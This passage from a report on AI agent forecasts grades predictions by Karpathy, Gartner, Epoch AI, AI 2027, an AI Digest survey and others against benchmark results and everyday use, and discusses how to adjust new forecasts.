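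AI researcher and OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy gave the best-known sceptical forecast in October 2025. He said that the industry had been overpredicting and that "the Decade of the Agent" was more accurate than the year of the agent. FutureSearch (2025) reports that when asked about the bottlenecks, he answered "Actually making it work". He named no milestone, so his forecast is hard to score. If he meant that agents will take until about 2035 to do a human employee's work, much earlier success would count against the forecast. Useful coding agents in 2025 and a flight assistant in 2029 are both compatible with it.

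The research company Gartner forecast in June 2025 that companies would cancel over 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value and poor control of risks. Companies drop many software projects, so a high cancellation rate would not show that agents don't work, and the remaining projects could still spread widely. Scoring the forecast requires counts of projects started and cancelled, which companies rarely publish. Gartner also complained that vendors were relabelling older products as agents, much as Nwana had noticed 30 years earlier, so the counts would depend on the definition of an agent.

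A forecast from Epoch AI is much easier to score because it specifies a task, the services involved and two dates, which few public forecasts about assistants do. The task is to move an article from Google Docs to the newsletter service Substack and to Epoch's own website. When the forecaster tried it with ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, the agent transferred only part of the text and handled the footnotes badly. The forecast gives a 10% chance that an agent can do the whole job, very slowly, by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by mid-2028.

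| Forecast | Due | Milestone | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simo: trusted assistants that act by themselves | January 2027 | Dependable, unattended | Almost certain to miss for purchases |
| Gartner: over 40% of agent projects cancelled | End of 2027 | None | No reliable count |
| Epoch AI: move an article between services | 50% by mid-2028 | Shown | Open |
| Suleyman: everybody has an assistant | September 2028 | Widely used | Open, with far to go |
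| Gates: anyone online can have an assistant | November 2028 | Released | Open; payments are the main gap |
| Karpathy: a decade of agents | About 2035 | Unclear | Open |

Experts on a standing panel also expect AI to assist in 18% of US work hours by 2030, according to Gizmodo. That would be wide use, but the figure counts any kind of help, including a chatbot that drafts an email. Even if the forecast comes true, it will provide little evidence about assistants that complete errands.

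### AI 2027

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario that describes the near future almost month by month. Most of it concerns AI that speeds up AI research, but it begins in mid-2025 with agents advertised as a "personal assistant". They can order a burrito or add up a spreadsheet, and they ask before buying anything, but they struggle to win many users.

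AI 2027's forecast about AI assistants in 2025 was accurate. The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote the scenario, graded its 2025 predictions in February 2026 and cites the travel booking in ChatGPT agent's launch post as a close match. The forecast was fairly easy to make, since it looked only a few months ahead and Operator was already on sale. Still, AI 2027 predicted both rapid technical progress and little everyday use, a combination that many forecasters of the period did not expect.

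The scenario also predicted a score of 65% on OSWorld by mid-2025, up from 38% for Operator. *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025) argued in mid-July that agents were behind schedule. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) gave a more favorable assessment in October, after Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62% on September 29 and another system scored 70% on October 3. Based on those scores, the prediction came true one or two months late.

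The forecast referred to the original OSWorld, but both later scores come from OSWorld-Verified, the repaired version of the test. The repairs raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 28% to 36% and lowered Operator's from 38% to 31%, so there is no simple way to convert scores between versions. In the comments on *Checking in on AI-2027*, a critic first put the best comparable score at about 56%, but later accepted that it was uncertain which version gives higher scores.

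The 70% is also a weak guide for forecasting assistants because the system used GPT-5 to make ten attempts at each task and then chose one. That method is no use to a traveller who would pay for every attempt. OSWorld's tasks are also short, and Epoch AI found that only about 12% need more than 20 steps. Even an accurate forecast of this score would have left most of the uncertainty about errands unresolved.

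To grade the scenario as a whole, its authors divided the speed of real progress by the speed they had predicted, so 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, they had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%, about a fifth of the expected gain. OpenAI's revenue exceeded the prediction, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

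Overall, they estimated that measured progress had run at roughly 65% of the predicted speed. That figure is an average over categories, while averaging the 15 separate predictions gives 75%, and the median is 84%. They preferred the lower figure because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power and would otherwise dominate, and to their credit, this choice made their forecast look worse. Even so, the forecasters graded themselves, and Kurzweil's case showed how much that can matter.

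### A survey about 2025

*AI 2027* gives the views of a few people, whereas a survey by the website AI Digest, which Epoch AI helped to analyse, collected forecasts from 421 people around the start of 2025. About three-quarters said they had some professional or academic experience in AI. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so the group expected faster progress than most people do.

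| Question for the end of 2025 | Value given at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research (expert level = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath: very hard maths problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld: short computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing bugs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
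| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The median forecast was nearly exact for two benchmarks, too low for two and too high for one. It was too low on Cybench, where some respondents thought companies would avoid publishing high scores because these would draw attention to the danger of cyberattacks. It was too high on SWE-bench Verified, where many expected scores to climb quickly until they levelled off near 90%. Scores fell short of that, and Epoch AI found no clear reason. Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts, made in the same months, were also too low on Cybench and too high on SWE-bench Verified.

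The revenue forecast was the worst of the set. Part of the error came from an outdated baseline of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year, the three companies' total was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and few expected the 4.8-fold growth that occurred. Doubling or tripling the newer figure would have given at most $19.2 billion, so correcting the baseline removes only about a fifth of the error.

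An outdated starting figure also affected a more recent survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked for the longest time horizon at 80% success that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The median forecast was 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) and 3 for the general public. When the survey opened on April 20, the best published figure was 1.5 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR added a model with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

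The deadline is still a few weeks away, but the public's median is already too low, and the other two almost certainly are. METR reportedly found in its November update that the newest models can do tasks that take a person about a week. Even if that figure is for a 50% success rate and the 80% horizon is six times shorter, the 80% horizon would be nearly seven hours. At the other extreme, the AI Futures Project says that a typical model run at the speed of *AI 2027* gives an 80% horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026, some 35 times the experts' figure for the same date. That projection is probably too high.

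### Whether benchmark forecasts run low and forecasts of use run high

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has suggested that models become more impressive as quickly as optimists about AI progress expect, but more useful only as quickly as sceptics expect. If so, forecasters would tend to underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate everyday use. Epoch AI thinks its survey largely supports Patel, apart from the revenue result.

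The evidence weakly suggests that benchmark forecasts have been too low. On the four tests in the survey scored in percentages, the median forecast was on average 6.5 points too low, or 2 points without Cybench. The panel's forecast of time horizons was also too low. According to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal result by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems achieved that result in July 2025. But *AI 2027* was too high on both OSWorld and SWE-bench Verified, so the direction of the error depends on who is forecasting.

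Forecasts of use are even harder to generalise about. Apple's and Weil's were too high, at least for dependable use, and Simo's is about to prove too high as well. The survey's revenue forecast was far too low. But revenue includes what customers pay for all kinds of AI, much of it chat and coding, so it can double even if no assistant runs unattended errands such as changing a flight. The pattern could therefore hold for unattended errands but not for use in general.

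The comparison is also confounded because different kinds of forecasters made the two sets of forecasts. Most of the benchmark forecasts come from panels that answered precise questions, while most of the overoptimistic forecasts of use come from executives with products to sell. Executives may just be more optimistic than panels. A fair test would need the same people to forecast both benchmark results and use at the same time.

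Planned Obsolescence (2026), a newsletter about AI, comes close. In January 2026 its author listed some tasks that AI had about an 80% chance of being able to do by the end of the year, and some harder ones with about a 20% chance. By August 13, the results differed by subject:

| Subject | Task given 80% | Task given 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad: done | Write a paper fit for a top journal: the mathematics arguably done, the writing in doubt |
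| Organising events | Plan a child's party for about 20 guests: unclear | Plan a wedding for 100: far from done |

Planning the child's party is very similar to the errands this report covers. The agent has to find a date, send invitations, track replies, and order food and a cake within a budget. Planned Obsolescence says that "it feels like every component is there", yet nobody seems to be using agents this way. Two AI models that helped with the scoring disagreed about whether an agent had probably planned such a party without anyone reporting it. Planned Obsolescence also suggests that an agent could perhaps plan one, but only with more set-up and expense than a child's party is worth.

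Maths therefore advanced much faster than this forecaster expected, while events were roughly on schedule. This gap supports Patel, but the forecast for errands wasn't clearly too high. The 80% forecast will have failed if nobody documents such a party by the end of December, but a good forecaster expects one in five 80% forecasts to fail. *AI 2027* and the survey also each include both kinds of forecast from the same people. The *AI 2027* forecasts were too high for benchmarks but right about the low use of assistants, while the survey's were slightly too low for benchmarks and far too low for revenue. None of these three sets of forecasts shows the full pattern.

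So the evidence supports a narrower claim. Panels have somewhat underestimated test scores, and companies have overestimated how soon people could rely on their assistants. Several results would count against it:

- New panel forecasts of benchmark scores turn out too high about as often as too low.
- Companies deliver dependable assistants by the dates they announce.
- A panel forecasts both a benchmark and a count of completed errands, such as agents' share of Uber orders, and underestimates the errands by more.

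The last of these would be the most informative because it keeps the forecasters the same. One or two questions would be too few to give an answer. With 20 such pairs, an even split would be good evidence that the pattern came from comparing different people.

### How far to move a new forecast

The size of a correction should depend on what the forecast already includes. In the earlier example, the components of a flight assistant had a 65% chance of being ready by the end of 2028, and allowing for the integration lag reduced the chance of a practical assistant by then to 33.5%.

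Suppose the forecaster accepts both parts of the narrower claim. AI systems reached 60% on OSWorld about three months earlier than the survey predicted, at least on the repaired version of the test, so she makes her forecast for the components three months earlier. The long delays at Apple and Amazon suggest a longer integration lag, although some of that time was spent improving the components. She changes her probabilities for a lag of zero, one and two years from 20%, 50% and 30% to 10%, 40% and 50%.

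| Version | Practical by the end of 2028 | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 33.5% | August 2029 |
| Longer lag only | 25.5% | December 2029 |
| Longer lag, and components three months earlier | 32% | September 2029 |

The two corrections nearly cancel each other out, so a forecast that already includes a sensible lag needs little change. A forecaster who ignored the lag would give 65% for the end of 2028, about twice the corrected figure. These percentages still don't account for the gates.

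State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own one-year forecasts about AI since 2018, and counts 33 hits (48%), 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its forecasters wrote them to be checkable and had no assistant to sell. When a company promises a dependable assistant for next year, a forecaster should therefore start with a probability well below 48%, and raise it if the company publishes success rates for whole errands.
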